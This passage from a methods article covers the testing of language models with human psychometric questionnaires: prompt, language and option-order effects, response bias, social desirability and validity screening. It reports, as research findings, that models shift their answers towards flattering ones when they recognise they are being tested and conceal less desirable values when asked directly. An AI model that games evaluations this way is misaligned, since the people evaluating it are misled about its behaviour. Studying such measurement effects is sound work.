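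Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour, which seems too strong for the largest models they tested. They found that larger models varied less, but they note that this could be because those models also gave more extreme scores, and answers near the end of a scale have less room to vary. Most of the models in these comparisons date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may differ.

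The order of the questions can matter only in a running conversation, but their wording matters in either format. The same researchers used another model to help write 100 paraphrases of every question and checked them by hand. Paraphrasing made answers more variable than reordering alone did in the four large models, but they found no significant difference in the smaller ones. Using a larger model therefore does not obviously reduce the effect of wording.

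### Order and labels of the answer options

The concern about answer options comes from multiple-choice exams. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) cites three papers from 2024 on how strongly the order of the options affects models' choices. To counter this effect, the study asked each four-option question four times, with every option appearing once in every position, and averaged the results.

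A tester can reverse a graded scale but can't sensibly shuffle it, because "nearly every day" could land between "not at all" and "several days". The prompts in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) present each item twice, with the scale running once from high to low and once from low to high. Evidence on how much the direction matters is mixed. *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian leanings in models, cites consistent signs that models tend to choose whichever option comes last, yet reversing the options in its own rating-scale questions had only small effects. Asking in both directions is an easy precaution, since it only doubles the number of requests. Because it leaves the item itself unchanged, it can't replace the comparison of forward- and reverse-keyed items in the next section.

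Researchers have given labels less separate attention. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of the field, describes an earlier test of 2,500 configurations that varied the labels along with the instructions, items, language and order. Such a test shows how stable the scores are overall, but attributing a shift to the labels requires changing only the labels.

### The assigned role and the unanswered items

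Testers often put instructions about how to answer in the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's first message. They give these instructions largely because models refuse many items. *AIPsychoBench* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave six models 777 questions from 21 questionnaires. With no added prompt, 70.1% of the answers were valid on average. A short prompt that cast the model as someone taking a psychological test and asked for authentic feelings and thoughts raised this to 90.4%. The rate rose from 56.5% to 97.7% for GPT-4 and from 49.9% to 77.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

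To see whether the role changed the scores, Xie and colleagues compared results with and without the role prompt on 112 subscales. The average shifts were 3.3% of the maximum score upwards and 2.1% downwards, which they consider a reasonable margin. However, the comparison covers only items that the model answered both times. It therefore leaves out the answers that the role prompt was meant to obtain, which the model would otherwise withhold. A model that rates its sadness only after being told to speak from authentic feeling is answering in an assigned role.

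Shao and colleagues took the opposite approach and told their models to answer "N/A" if an item had no stable equivalent in an AI. They asked up to five times and kept the first valid answer, so their figures leave out initial refusals that were followed by an answer. Even so, 13.3% of items still had no answer, ranging from 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Items on emotional stability went unanswered 27.4% of the time, compared with less than 3.4% for items on dominance or sadistic impulses. Emotional stability is the trait in this battery closest to anxiety, so items on clinical questionnaires may well go unanswered too.

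How the tester scores unanswered items can decide whether a model reaches the cutoff. Suppose a model declines three GAD-7 items and answers "more than half the days" to the other four. Its total is 8 if the tester counts the missing answers as zeros, and 14 if the tester fills them in with the average of the other answers. Only the second total reaches the cutoff. Shao and colleagues averaged the answered items, whereas Tosato and colleagues discarded a whole run if any answer was invalid. Either rule is defensible, but testers have to report which one they used and how many items were missing.

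### Temperature and reasoning

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each next piece of text. At zero, the model picks the most probable one, which should produce the same answer every time. Xie and colleagues used a temperature of zero but warn that answers can still vary, so they averaged five runs.

A temperature of zero also hides how close the model was to choosing another answer. If a model gives "several days" a probability of 51% and "not at all" 49%, the tester sees "several days" in nearly every run and may conclude that the model is certain. Repeated runs at a higher temperature would reveal the near tie. Shao and colleagues left the temperature at each provider's default, which is closer to what users get. But defaults differ between providers, so some of the difference between two models may come from the settings.

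Tosato and colleagues found that letting a model reason before it answers usually made its answers more variable from run to run, even though most models whose probabilities they could measure became more confident in each answer. They think this happens because the model writes a different justification each time and follows it to a different conclusion. ChatGPT's totals also differed between its thinking settings, so a tester should treat the reasoning setting as part of the respondent's description.

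### Language

Xie and colleagues translated their questionnaires into seven languages and compared the results with English. They found shifts of 5% to 20.2% of the maximum score on 43 of the 112 subscales. The largest was on a subscale about basing one's self-worth on God's love, where models scored higher in Arabic. Optimism scores were 6.4% lower in Japanese. On the GAD-7, shifts of 5% to 20% would be roughly one to four points, and the severity bands are five points wide.

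Xie and colleagues attribute the shifts to the text that models learn from in each language. But they used machine translation and had two researchers check a sample, so a clumsy or slightly stronger phrase could explain some of the shifts. Test developers who translate a questionnaire for people face the same problem, and they usually collect new data before reusing a norm.

Shao and colleagues found that models tested in Chinese tended to score higher on loyalty, authority and purity than they did in English, and lower on fairness, agreeableness and emotional stability. The models also left fewer items unanswered in Chinese (9.5%) than in English (17.2%). Kimi-K2 left 6.5% unanswered in Chinese and 34.1% in English. Because the language of the test raises some scores and lowers others, a tester can't correct for it by adding the same constant to every total.

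### Items about bodies and the past two weeks

Some clinical items refer to things a chatbot doesn't have, such as muscles or a fortnight to look back on. Testers can leave these items unchanged, but then the model may make up an answer. They can also let the model decline, but then the total is incomplete. Rewording seems like the sensible compromise, and Tosato and colleagues tried it on their two personality questionnaires, for example by changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects".

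The new items didn't significantly change how much the answers varied, so the human wording can't be the only cause of the instability. The models were also less certain of each answer. But the example shows that rewording can change what an item measures. A model that reviews computer code for faults focuses on negative aspects because that is its task, which isn't evidence of depression. Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that their version can't claim the validity of the original. A reworded clinical scale needs its own cutoff, just as a self-rated version of an observer's scale does.

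### Splitting the variance

With so many choices, a tester needs to know how much of the difference between scores comes from the models and how much from the way of testing. The usual method is to give every model the test under every condition, several times, and divide up the variation. For model m under condition c in run r,

score = overall mean + effect of m + effect of c + interaction of m and c + run-to-run variation

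The interaction is the part of a model's response to a condition that other models don't share. Shao and colleagues fitted an equation of this form with language as the condition. A small invented example shows how the calculation works. Two models take the GAD-7 twice under a neutral prompt and twice under a warm one:

| | Neutral prompt | Warm prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0, 2 | 15, 17 |
| Model B | 4, 6 | 9, 11 |

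The overall mean is 8. The neutral totals average 3 and the warm ones 13, so each condition lies 5 points from the mean. Squaring this distance and summing over the eight totals gives 8 × 25 = 200. The models average 8.5 and 7.5, each 0.5 from the mean, which gives 8 × 0.25 = 2. Adding the two effects would put Model A at 3.5 under the neutral prompt, but it averaged 1. The other three cells are also off by 2.5, so the interaction contributes 8 × 6.25 = 50. Every total lies one point from the average of its cell, which adds 8.

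| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | 200 | 77% |
| Model and condition together | 50 | 19% |
| Repetition | 8 | 3% |
| Model | 2 | 1% |

The prompt matters far more than the model here, but the second row is a bigger problem. If a warm prompt added ten points to every model's score, the models' ranking would stay the same. In the example, however, Model B looks more anxious under the neutral prompt and Model A looks more anxious under the warm one, so which model is more anxious depends on the prompt.

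Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes that might matter to them, such as shutdown, using five question formats and five repetitions. The main analysis covered five models because the other three gave too few usable answers. Of the variation that distinguished one model's preferences from another's, 87.6% changed with the format and only 12.4% held across formats. The share that changed with format averaged 28% in simulated data where format had no effect. Hung's formats differ more than two wordings of a questionnaire do, since one requires a choice and another a rate of exchange. Formats with nearly the same question produced closely matching results. The result also varied by topic, and preferences about human oversight were fairly consistent across formats.

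The wording of a prompt can shift a persona's score by several points even when it explains little of the variance across personas. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues attributed 92.3% of the variance in self-reported ADHD scores to the persona, 0.3% to the model and 0.5% to the wording of the prompt. These shares depend on how much the personas differ, and theirs ranged from almost no symptoms to severe ones, which makes the other effects look small. For the moderate persona alone, three wordings meant to be equivalent gave averages of 15.1, 19.3 and 21.1. A six-point gap on a 36-point scale could easily decide whether a score crosses a cutoff, so a tester should look at the differences in points as well as the percentages.

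### Many runs under one prompt

Running a test many times on a language model is easy and looks rigorous, but repeated runs with one prompt don't show how much the score depends on the prompt. Suppose a researcher tests Model A from the example 200 times, always with the warm prompt, and gets an average of 16.0 with a standard deviation of 1.4. The standard error is 0.1, so 16.0 is a precise estimate of the model's average score under the warm prompt, but the same model averages 1 under the neutral prompt.

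For one model tested under c conditions with r runs in each, the variance of the average is

(variance between conditions) / c + (variance between runs) / (c × r)

More runs shrink only the second term, sampling noise. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes the same point about models that grade other models' work. Repeated samples from one prompt measure sampling noise but not the effect of the prompt's phrasing.

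Hung used the results on preferences to estimate how reliable a model's profile would be in studies of other sizes, where 1 would mean that a new set of formats and runs reproduced it perfectly:

| Question formats | 1 run each | 5 runs each | 10 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 40 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Running one format ten times takes as many answers per outcome as running ten formats once each, but the second design is about three times as reliable. *Measured or Real?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from tests of knowledge and reasoning. A single prompt configuration measured how hard each question was for a model with a reliability of at most 0.65. Averaging over 32 combinations of wording, option order and number of worked examples raised the reliability to at least 0.85 for every model that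 did better than guessing. Those questions have right answers, unlike the items on a symptom questionnaire, which might need more combinations or might never produce stable scores.

The five runs by Shao and colleagues agreed well for most models, with GPT-5.4 among the most consistent and Kimi-K2 less so, but every run used the same prompt and item order. Models also had recognisable ways of answering. A classifier trained on the scored answers from four runs could name the model behind a fifth with 81% to 83% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. When it was trained in one language and tested in the other, its best accuracy was 73% from Chinese to English and 78% from English to Chinese. A second, very similar prompt changed some models' scores more than others', but Shao and colleagues ran it two months later, so model updates may explain part of the change.

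### People are affected by the setting too

The setting affects people's answers too, and psychologists still use questionnaires, but the effect is larger in models. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) had models play characters, let them converse on different topics and then measured the characters' values. Every model was less stable across topics than people are, even though the comparison favoured the models. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) also found models more volatile than people over repeated measurements and strongly affected by changes in the input.

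Both studies used older models, and neither settles how large the gap is for each kind of change. Tosato and colleagues plot human averages and spreads beside their results, but those describe differences between people, not how far 250 reorderings would move one person's answers.

For people, a standard procedure deals with most of the remaining problems. The patients whose scores were used to set the GAD-7 cutoff all answered its items in the same order. If that order raises everyone's total by half a point, the cutoff already includes the half point, and the comparison is fair for a new patient who takes the form the same way. Most of the reasons for a patient's answers, such as poor sleep or a frightening month at work, are also present before and after the test, so a score from ten minutes in a waiting room can give some indication of how the patient feels during the rest of the week.

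A tester could impose an equally strict procedure on models, with one prompt, one language and fixed settings. This would make results easier to reproduce, and everyone who publishes such scores should do at least that much. But it would not make the human cutoffs valid or remove the interaction between model and condition. A tester who fixed the prompt would report only one column of the table above, and another tester might have chosen the other column and ranked the models in reverse.

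The chosen prompt also may not resemble the conditions in which people use the model. A patient stays the same person after the test, but a company can change how a model answers by adding its own system prompt. Someone evaluating a companionship app should test it with the app's own prompt, after the kinds of conversations its users have, and report the range of scores across those conversations.

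## Separating response style from content

Fixing the prompt, language and settings makes a score easier to reproduce, but the same score can still have different causes. A model that marks "more than half the days" for all seven GAD-7 items may be responding to their descriptions of anxiety, or it may favour that option whatever the question. A tendency to choose one end of the scale, or one labelled option, regardless of the item's content is called a response bias. The form psychologists know best in people is acquiescence, the tendency to agree.

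Reverse-keyed items can expose a habit of agreeing regardless of content. A worried person agrees with "I worry about things" and disagrees with "I keep my cool", whereas someone who agrees with everything agrees with both. With enough items of each kind, a researcher can estimate how much a respondent's answers depend on the content and how much on the habit.

### Trait and bias in one equation

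Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, made this estimate for 56 language models. They assume that every answer has the form

answer = m + k × (θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the answer scale, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The key k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The respondent's trait level is θ, measured on the same scale as the answers. The respondent's bias is b, which shifts every answer up the scale when positive and down when negative.

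Over many items the noise roughly averages out. Putting k = +1 into the equation gives the respondent's mean answer to the forward-keyed items, F, and putting k = −1 gives the mean answer to the reverse-keyed items, R:

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

The trait enters the two means with opposite signs and the bias enters them with the same sign. Subtracting R from F therefore removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

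θ = m + (F − R) / 2

b = (F + R) / 2 − m

Suppose a respondent averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed items of a five-point neuroticism scale and 3.4 on the reverse-keyed ones. The trait estimate is 3 + (4.2 − 3.4) / 2 = 3.4, a little above the midpoint. The bias estimate is (4.2 + 3.4) / 2 − 3 = 0.8, a strong tendency to choose higher numbers. The forward-keyed items alone would have given a score of 4.2, which looks clearly neurotic, while the reverse-keyed items alone, rescored so that high numbers mean high neuroticism, would have given 6 − 3.4 = 2.6, which is on the calm side. The gap of 1.6 is twice the bias.

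The same reasoning shows what drives the differences within a group. If respondents differ only in the trait, those with a higher F have a lower R, and the two means correlate negatively across the group. If they differ only in bias, F and R rise and fall together and correlate positively. When both vary independently, the covariance of F and R is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait, so its sign shows which is larger. With enough items for the noise to be negligible, each mean has a variance equal to the sum of the two, which gives the correlation

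ρ = (variance of b − variance of θ) / (variance of b + variance of θ)

and, after rearranging,

share of variance due to bias = (1 + ρ) / 2

A correlation of −1 means the differences come entirely from the trait, 0 means trait and bias contribute equally, and +1 means the differences come entirely from bias.

The model is deliberately simple and does not detect some careless respondents. A respondent who marks the midpoint for every item has F = R = 3, which gives an average trait estimate and zero bias. Answering at random gives nearly the same result. A respondent can therefore have a bias estimate near zero without having read the items.

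### Personality and risk scores from 56 models

Meyer and colleagues treated each model as one respondent and gave it every item in a fresh chat at temperature zero. Forty-six of the models had openly available weights and between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The other ten were proprietary, among them versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. The personality questionnaire had 300 items, with forward and reverse keying close to balanced on each of its five traits, and the researchers had answers to it from 20,993 people. These are the correlations between forward and reverse means:

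| Trait | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

For neuroticism, the formula gives a bias share of (1 + 0.68) / 2 = 84% in the models and (1 − 0.82) / 2 = 9% in people. Across the five traits, bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variation between models and 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same number to all 300 items. Excluding them lowered the correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74, so these five models alone don't explain the result. Dropping the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation changed the correlations very little, so the result doesn't depend on models misreading the word "not" either.

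The panel's 81% to 90% is the share of the differences between models that comes from bias, not the share of any one model's answers. If all 56 models read the items carefully and described the same calm, helpful assistant, they would hardly differ in the trait, and even a slight bias would account for most of the remaining differences. That doesn't seem to have happened, because the models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint of the scale, where a respondent who ignores content ends up. Still, the possibility is a reason to calculate b for the model under test before applying the panel's percentages to it.

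The study also shows why high internal consistency is poor evidence that a scale works on models. Meyer and colleagues added 24 instruments that measure attitudes to risk, both questionnaires and choice tasks such as lotteries, with data from 1,507 people. The resulting 29 instruments ranged from entirely forward-keyed to evenly balanced. In models, the average correlation between an instrument's items fell almost in a straight line as the keying became more balanced (r = −0.95). In people, the relationship was much weaker (r = −0.41). The pattern in models held across ten ways of asking, which differed in whether earlier items stayed visible, how the researchers extracted the answer and whether the answer scale was reversed.

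Response bias pushes all raw answers the same way, so it makes the items on an all-forward scale agree with each other. On a balanced scale, the scorer flips the answers to the half of the items that are reverse-keyed, so the same bias raises some item scores and lowers others. A ten-item balanced scale has 25 pairs of items with opposite keys and only 20 with the same key, so pure bias makes the average correlation between items slightly negative. Consistent with this, Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, fell below zero on some instruments, reaching −0.52 on one choice task.

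On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61 in models. A seven-item scale with that average would have an alpha of 0.92, the same as Spitzer and colleagues found for the GAD-7 in patients. Nobody has run this comparison for the GAD-7, but a panel of models could apparently match its reliability even if the models did not differ in anxiety.

Larger models were only slightly less biased. Among open-weight models, the correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −0.14 and −0.25, and was not statistically significant for any trait. Proprietary models were less biased than open-weight ones. Over the instruments that allow the comparison, the average size of the bias was 0.48 for open-weight models, 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.09 for the average human profile. The proprietary models' typical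 bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion, with neuroticism in between. A current commercial chatbot is therefore probably less biased than the headline figures indicate, though ten models are too few for a firm estimate.

Meyer and colleagues tested no questionnaires for anxiety or depression, although their risk battery included screens for problems with drugs, alcohol, nicotine and gambling. Neuroticism is the closest of their traits to clinical anxiety, but the amount of bias differed between the risk instruments (0.51) and the personality instruments (0.30), so its size on the GAD-7 is unknown.

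### Bias in both directions

Meyer and colleagues found models with biases on both sides of zero. Acquiescence caused by training that rewards agreeable answers does not explain this pattern, because it would push all the models towards the "agree" end. Each model's bias was fairly stable in direction and size within one questionnaire, but less so between questionnaires and choice tasks. They conclude that psychological profiles are artifacts of the instrument and not properties of the models. This is right about the traits but slightly overstated, because a bias that recurs within a questionnaire is also a property of the model.

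A separate experiment also failed to find acquiescence. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models to classify legal texts, for example by judging whether a sentence is a definition. Each question came in a neutral version with two named options and in versions that asked for a yes or a no. Models that tend to agree should accept the description more often when asked "Do you agree that this is a definition?" than when asked the neutral question. In English, all five accepted it less often. GPT-4o accepted the description 2,129 times out of 3,394 in the neutral version and 1,417 times when asked whether it agreed. In German and Polish, Braun found no consistent pattern.

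Braun concludes that the models lean towards the word "no" whatever it means, because "no" was also common in reply to "Do you disagree ...?" But all five models answered "no" to that question less often than consistency required. A consistent GPT-4o would have done so 2,129 times, once for each description it had accepted, but it did so only 1,476 times. The models seem instead to have been more likely to reject the description when the question mentioned agreeing or disagreeing. On either interpretation, a correction that assumes yea-saying would move these models' scores the wrong way.

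Models also differ in ways that bias does not explain. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities, such as how pleasant, concrete or morally good they are. They split the variance much as in the previous section's equation for model and condition, with words in place of conditions. The interaction between model and word accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for association with a gender. A model's own deviations on the other qualities also predicted its deviations on a given quality better than other models' deviations did.

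The models therefore differ in ways that depend on content, and researchers can find those differences with enough material. But rating the word "storm" is very different from reporting two weeks of worry, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences would persist in a conversation or predict any of a model's behavior.

### Clinical scales and respondents who ignore the items

How much response bias can distort a clinical total depends on the scoring key. The figures below follow from the scoring rules alone and describe hypothetical respondents who ignore the items.

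Three scales from the PsAIch therapy sessions differ in how many of their items are reverse-keyed. The GAD-7 has none. The Penn State Worry Questionnaire has 16 items scored from 1 to 5, and Hachette's *The CBT Handbook* (2025) lists items 1, 3, 8, 10 and 11 as reversed, including "I never worry about anything." The scale's page at NITRC, *Penn State Worry Questionnaire (PSWQ)*, counts scores of 60 and above as high worry. The Autism Spectrum Quotient has 50 statements, each worth one point or none. Going by the items in PhenX Toolkit's *Symptoms of Autism Spectrum Disorders*, agreeing earns the point on 24 statements and disagreeing earns it on 26, and the cutoff is 32.

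| | GAD-7 | Worry questionnaire | Autism quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible totals | 0–21 | 16–80 | 0–50 |
| Threshold | 10 | 60 | 32 |
| Always the highest option, or always "agree" | 21 | 60 | 24 |
| Always the lowest option, or always "disagree" | 0 | 36 | 26 |
| Random answers: average total | 10.5 | 48 | 25 |
| Random answers: chance of reaching the threshold | 63% | about 2% | about 3% |

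The random respondent picks every option with equal probability and answers each item independently. On the GAD-7, each item then averages 1.5, so the total of the seven items averages 10.5. The possible totals are symmetric around that average, so the total is 11 or above half of the time. Of the 16,384 equally likely ways to fill in the form, 2,128 give a total of exactly 10, which adds another 13%. The random respondent would therefore reach the cutoff of 10 and screen positive for generalised anxiety disorder about 63% of the time, and it would land in the severe band about 9% of the time.

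No chatbot in the therapy sessions seems to have answered at random, since random answers would not produce totals averaging 0.04 in one interview style and 14 in another. A steady bias towards one end of the response scale is a more realistic worry, and a GAD-7 total can't reveal it. When all items are worded in the same direction, the average answer is θ + b, where θ is the trait level and b is the bias, and there is no second equation to separate them. A total of 14, or an average of 2 per item, fits a trait level of 2 with no bias as well as a trait level of 1 with a bias of 1. Without the bias, the second respondent would have scored 7 and screened negative. A total of 0 is also ambiguous, because a respondent who always picks the leftmost option scores 0 too.

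Reverse-keyed items make some of the other PsAIch results more informative. ChatGPT's worry total of 80, the maximum, required the highest answer to eleven items and the lowest answer to the five reversed ones. Giving the highest answer to every item would have produced a total of only 60. Its total of 16 in the other format required the opposite answer to all sixteen items. ChatGPT's answers therefore followed the content of every item in both formats, but it described a different kind of respondent in each.

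Gemini's autism score of 38 also can't be explained entirely by a habit of agreeing or of disagreeing. At most 24 points can come from agreeing and at most 26 from disagreeing, so Gemini must have agreed with at least 12 of the items that score for agreement and disagreed with at least 14 of those that score for disagreement. Several other explanations remain. Models can produce a high or low score on request, as Han and colleagues showed, and a chatbot playing an autistic character would also give the answers that score points.

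Another limit of balanced keying is that it moves respondents who ignore the items towards the middle of the scale, where most people don't score. In *The Autism-Spectrum Quotient (AQ)*, the original report on the scale, 174 randomly selected adults averaged 16.4, with a standard deviation of 6.3. A respondent who answers at random will average 25, which is a T-score of about 64 against this comparison group. That is below the cutoff, which 80% of the autistic adults and 2% of the comparison group reached, but a reader who looked only at the T-score would call it elevated.

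### Answers that make a good impression

A respondent can also read every item carefully and give whichever answer looks best. Psychologists call this social desirability bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to 1950s research on people's tendency to claim desirable traits and reject undesirable ones.

Reverse keying doesn't remove the effect of trying to look good. Let d be the distance by which a respondent shifts its self-description to look good. For neuroticism d is negative, because people prefer to look calm. Such a respondent disagrees more with "I worry about things" and agrees more with "I keep my cool", just as a calmer person would. The means become F = θ + d + b and R = 2m − θ − d + b. The trait estimate, half their difference plus m, is now θ + d instead of θ, while the bias estimate, half their sum minus m, is still b. Meyer and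 colleagues make the same point. Some of the modest trait variance they found in models may therefore be differences in how favourably the models present themselves.

*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) tested models with a 100-item personality questionnaire, varying how many items appeared in each prompt. As the number rose from 1 to 20, GPT-4's average neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on a five-point scale, and its scores on the other four traits, which are more flattering, rose. The average change was 1.2 human standard deviations. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test had about the same effect as showing it five items at once, which suggests that its scores shifted because it recognised the test.

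They also rewrote the questionnaire so that every item was reverse-keyed. If GPT-4 had merely become more inclined to agree as the prompts grew longer, its trait scores should now have moved in the opposite direction. The scores still moved towards the desirable end, by 0.54 standard deviations. The effect was half its previous size, but the reason is unclear because the rewriting also added negations to the items.

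The models in that experiment date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones can do the same when told to. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 invented people with known personality profiles, answering once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, scores shifted significantly in the flattering direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait.

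Okada and colleagues then replaced the ratings with 30 pairs of statements. The two statements in each pair described different traits but were almost equally desirable. The respondent marked which statement was more accurate and by how much. Only 4 of the 45 combinations still shifted significantly. The researchers estimated trait levels from these comparisons using item response theory (IRT), a family of models that give the probability of each answer as a function of the latent trait and properties of the item. The estimated profiles matched the assigned ones less closely than those from the ratings did, though most of the correlations stayed at 0.50 or above. Part of that loss may come from having 30 answers instead of 60.

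In the experiment, models were told to make a good impression while playing someone else, so it doesn't show how favorably they present themselves without that instruction. Some evidence suggests that they still try to look good. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, cites a study in which models avoided claiming less desirable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly but revealed them when asked indirectly.

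On a symptom scale, the flattering answer is usually "not at all", so social desirability would tend to lower the total and hide symptoms. This fits the zeros that ChatGPT produced when it saw the whole GAD-7 at once, but not Gemini's totals, which rose in the same format. A chatbot playing a therapy client may also be pulled toward reporting more symptoms, because the role calls for distress. *Development and validation of the Penn State Worry Questionnaire* (1990) reported that social desirability did not influence people's answers to that questionnaire, but this gives little reassurance about a chatbot whose total depended so heavily on the format.

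Matched pairs would be difficult to build from the GAD-7. Every item describes something unwelcome, so "Trouble relaxing" would need a partner that is equally unwelcome but unrelated to anxiety. Nobody has tried this for a symptom scale given to models, and the resulting test would have no established cutoff.

### Screening before interpretation

Long questionnaires that psychologists use to assess mental disorders, such as the MMPI-3 and the Personality Assessment Inventory, routinely include validity scales, which are sets of items or indices that detect distorted or careless answering. Different scales detect contradictory or fixed answers, exaggerated problems, and an implausibly good impression. Psychologists check the validity scales first and do not interpret the clinical scores if the validity scores are too high.

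Cacioli (2026), in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, adapted this procedure to language models in April 2026. The data were reports of confidence, not symptoms. Twenty models answered 524 questions, and after each answer the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it was correct. Six indices, named after their clinical counterparts, summarise these choices:

| Index | What it measures |
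|---|---|
| L | Share of wrong answers that the model keeps |
| K | Share of wrong answers that it bets on |
| F | Share of answers it withdraws on questions where at least 85% of models keep theirs |
| Fp | Share of correct answers that it withdraws |
| RBS | Withdrawal rate for correct answers minus withdrawal rate for wrong ones |
| TRIN | Share of its more common choice, keep or withdraw |

For instance, if a model keeps 95% or more of its wrong answers, its L is too high for its confidence to be useful, because it hardly ever flags a mistake. By these rules, Cacioli judged four of the twenty models invalid: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a reasoning version of Qwen, and the small Gemma 3 1B. DeepSeek-R1 was the most striking case because it seemed to withdraw its correct answers and keep its wrong ones.

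That result was an error, and Cacioli (2026) withdrew the earlier figures in November 2026 in *Screen Before You Interpret*. DeepSeek-R1 had declined to answer 71 of the 72 questions in one part of the test, but the testing software recorded each refusal as an answer that the model kept and bet on, and the scoring marked it wrong. After dropping that part and tightening the rules, Cacioli counts one invalid model, four indeterminate ones and fifteen valid ones. DeepSeek-R1 is still the invalid one, now because it withdrew 95% of its correct answers, which makes its withdrawals useless for filtering out errors. It made only six errors in the remaining questions, too few to tell whether it was more confident when wrong than when right.

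The correction exposed a second weakness in the April rules, which passed a simulated respondent that kept 80% of its answers at random. The paper had counted this as a correct decision. Under the new rules, a model is valid only if its choices measurably track which answers are right, and the random respondent passes in 2% to 3% of simulations. The verdicts still depend heavily on which questions are used. When Cacioli repeatedly screened random halves of the questions, only 6 of the 20 models received their original verdict at least 90% of the time. The main reason is that capable models make few errors, and it takes at least 35 errors to certify that a model keeps nearly all of its wrong answers. Verdicts also depended on how the models were asked. The three Gemma models passed on keep-or-withdraw choices but failed at two of the thresholds that Cacioli applied to their confidence ratings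 from 0 to 100.

### Adapting the checks to symptom scales

Most of the six indices have no direct equivalent for the GAD-7. L, K, Fp and RBS compare the model's choices with answers that are known to be right or wrong, and "Trouble relaxing" has no correct answer for a chatbot. F could be adapted to compare a model with other models, but a model can answer unusually for a chatbot without answering carelessly. A tester can calculate TRIN for any questionnaire because it requires only the share of the most common option. But on the GAD-7 a higher answer always indicates more anxiety, so a severely anxious patient and a respondent who favors the right-hand column both mark the same option seven times. TRIN becomes useful only if the form also contains reverse-worded items, on which a consistent respondent has to choose the opposite end of the scale.

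The lesson about handling missing answers does carry over, and it is the easiest to apply. A tester should keep the raw replies, count any values the software filled in for refused items, and exclude those values before looking at the total.

A tester can also add items solely to check the others. A few reverse-worded items, such as "I have found it easy to relax", would let the tester estimate b in the same session as the GAD-7. Two differently worded items about the same symptom would show whether the answers agree. Questions with a known answer, such as one about something earlier in the conversation, would catch a model that answers without reading. Reversing the answer scale on half the items might also let the tester estimate b, without any new wording, though Meyer and colleagues note that nobody has tested this.

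These checks can disqualify a total, but no study has shown that models that pass them give accurate totals. Nobody has set thresholds for the checks on symptom scales, and the Gemma results suggest that a model that passes in one format may fail in another. The added items could also affect the answers to the original seven if they are all asked in the same conversation. A model that consistently plays an anxious character could pass every check, because its answers would follow the content with almost no bias, but its total would describe the character rather than the model.

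## Testing whether the items measure the same thing in models and people

A model's answers can follow the content of every item and still not be comparable with a person's. A patient's answer to "Trouble relaxing" may be good evidence of anxiety, while a chatbot's answer may depend mostly on whether its developer trained it to deny having a body. Psychologists face a milder version of this problem when they translate a questionnaire or give an adult scale to teenagers. They test for it by comparing how answers to each item vary with the trait in each group.

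### From a trait level to an answer

Item response theory supplies the equations for this. For an item with two possible answers, the two-parameter model gives the probability of the answer that counts towards the trait:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − s)))

Here θ is the respondent's trait level, scaled so that the reference group has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The item's severity, s, is the trait level at which a respondent is as likely to say yes as no. An item about constant dread has a high severity because only very anxious people say yes to it. The item's discrimination, a, determines how steeply the probability of a yes rises with trait level around that point. If a is close to 0, anxious and calm respondents answer alike, so the item is useless.

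A GAD-7 item has four answers, scored 0 to 3, so a respondent can climb three steps. The graded response model gives each step its own severity:

P(answer of k or higher) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − s_k))), for k = 1, 2 and 3

The probability of one particular answer is the difference between two neighbouring values. Suppose that all seven items have a discrimination of 2 and severities of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. With these invented numbers, the answers come out as follows:

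| Trait level | Not at all | Several days | More than half the days | Nearly every day | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 22% | 4% | 1% | 2.3 |
| 1 | 27% | 46% | 22% | 5% | 7.3 |
| 2 | 5% | 22% | 46% | 27% | 13.7 |

Interpreting a total means running this calculation backwards. A doctor who sees a total of 14 infers a trait level about two standard deviations above average. This inference depends on the values of a and s, which researchers estimate from people.

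### What the equations assume

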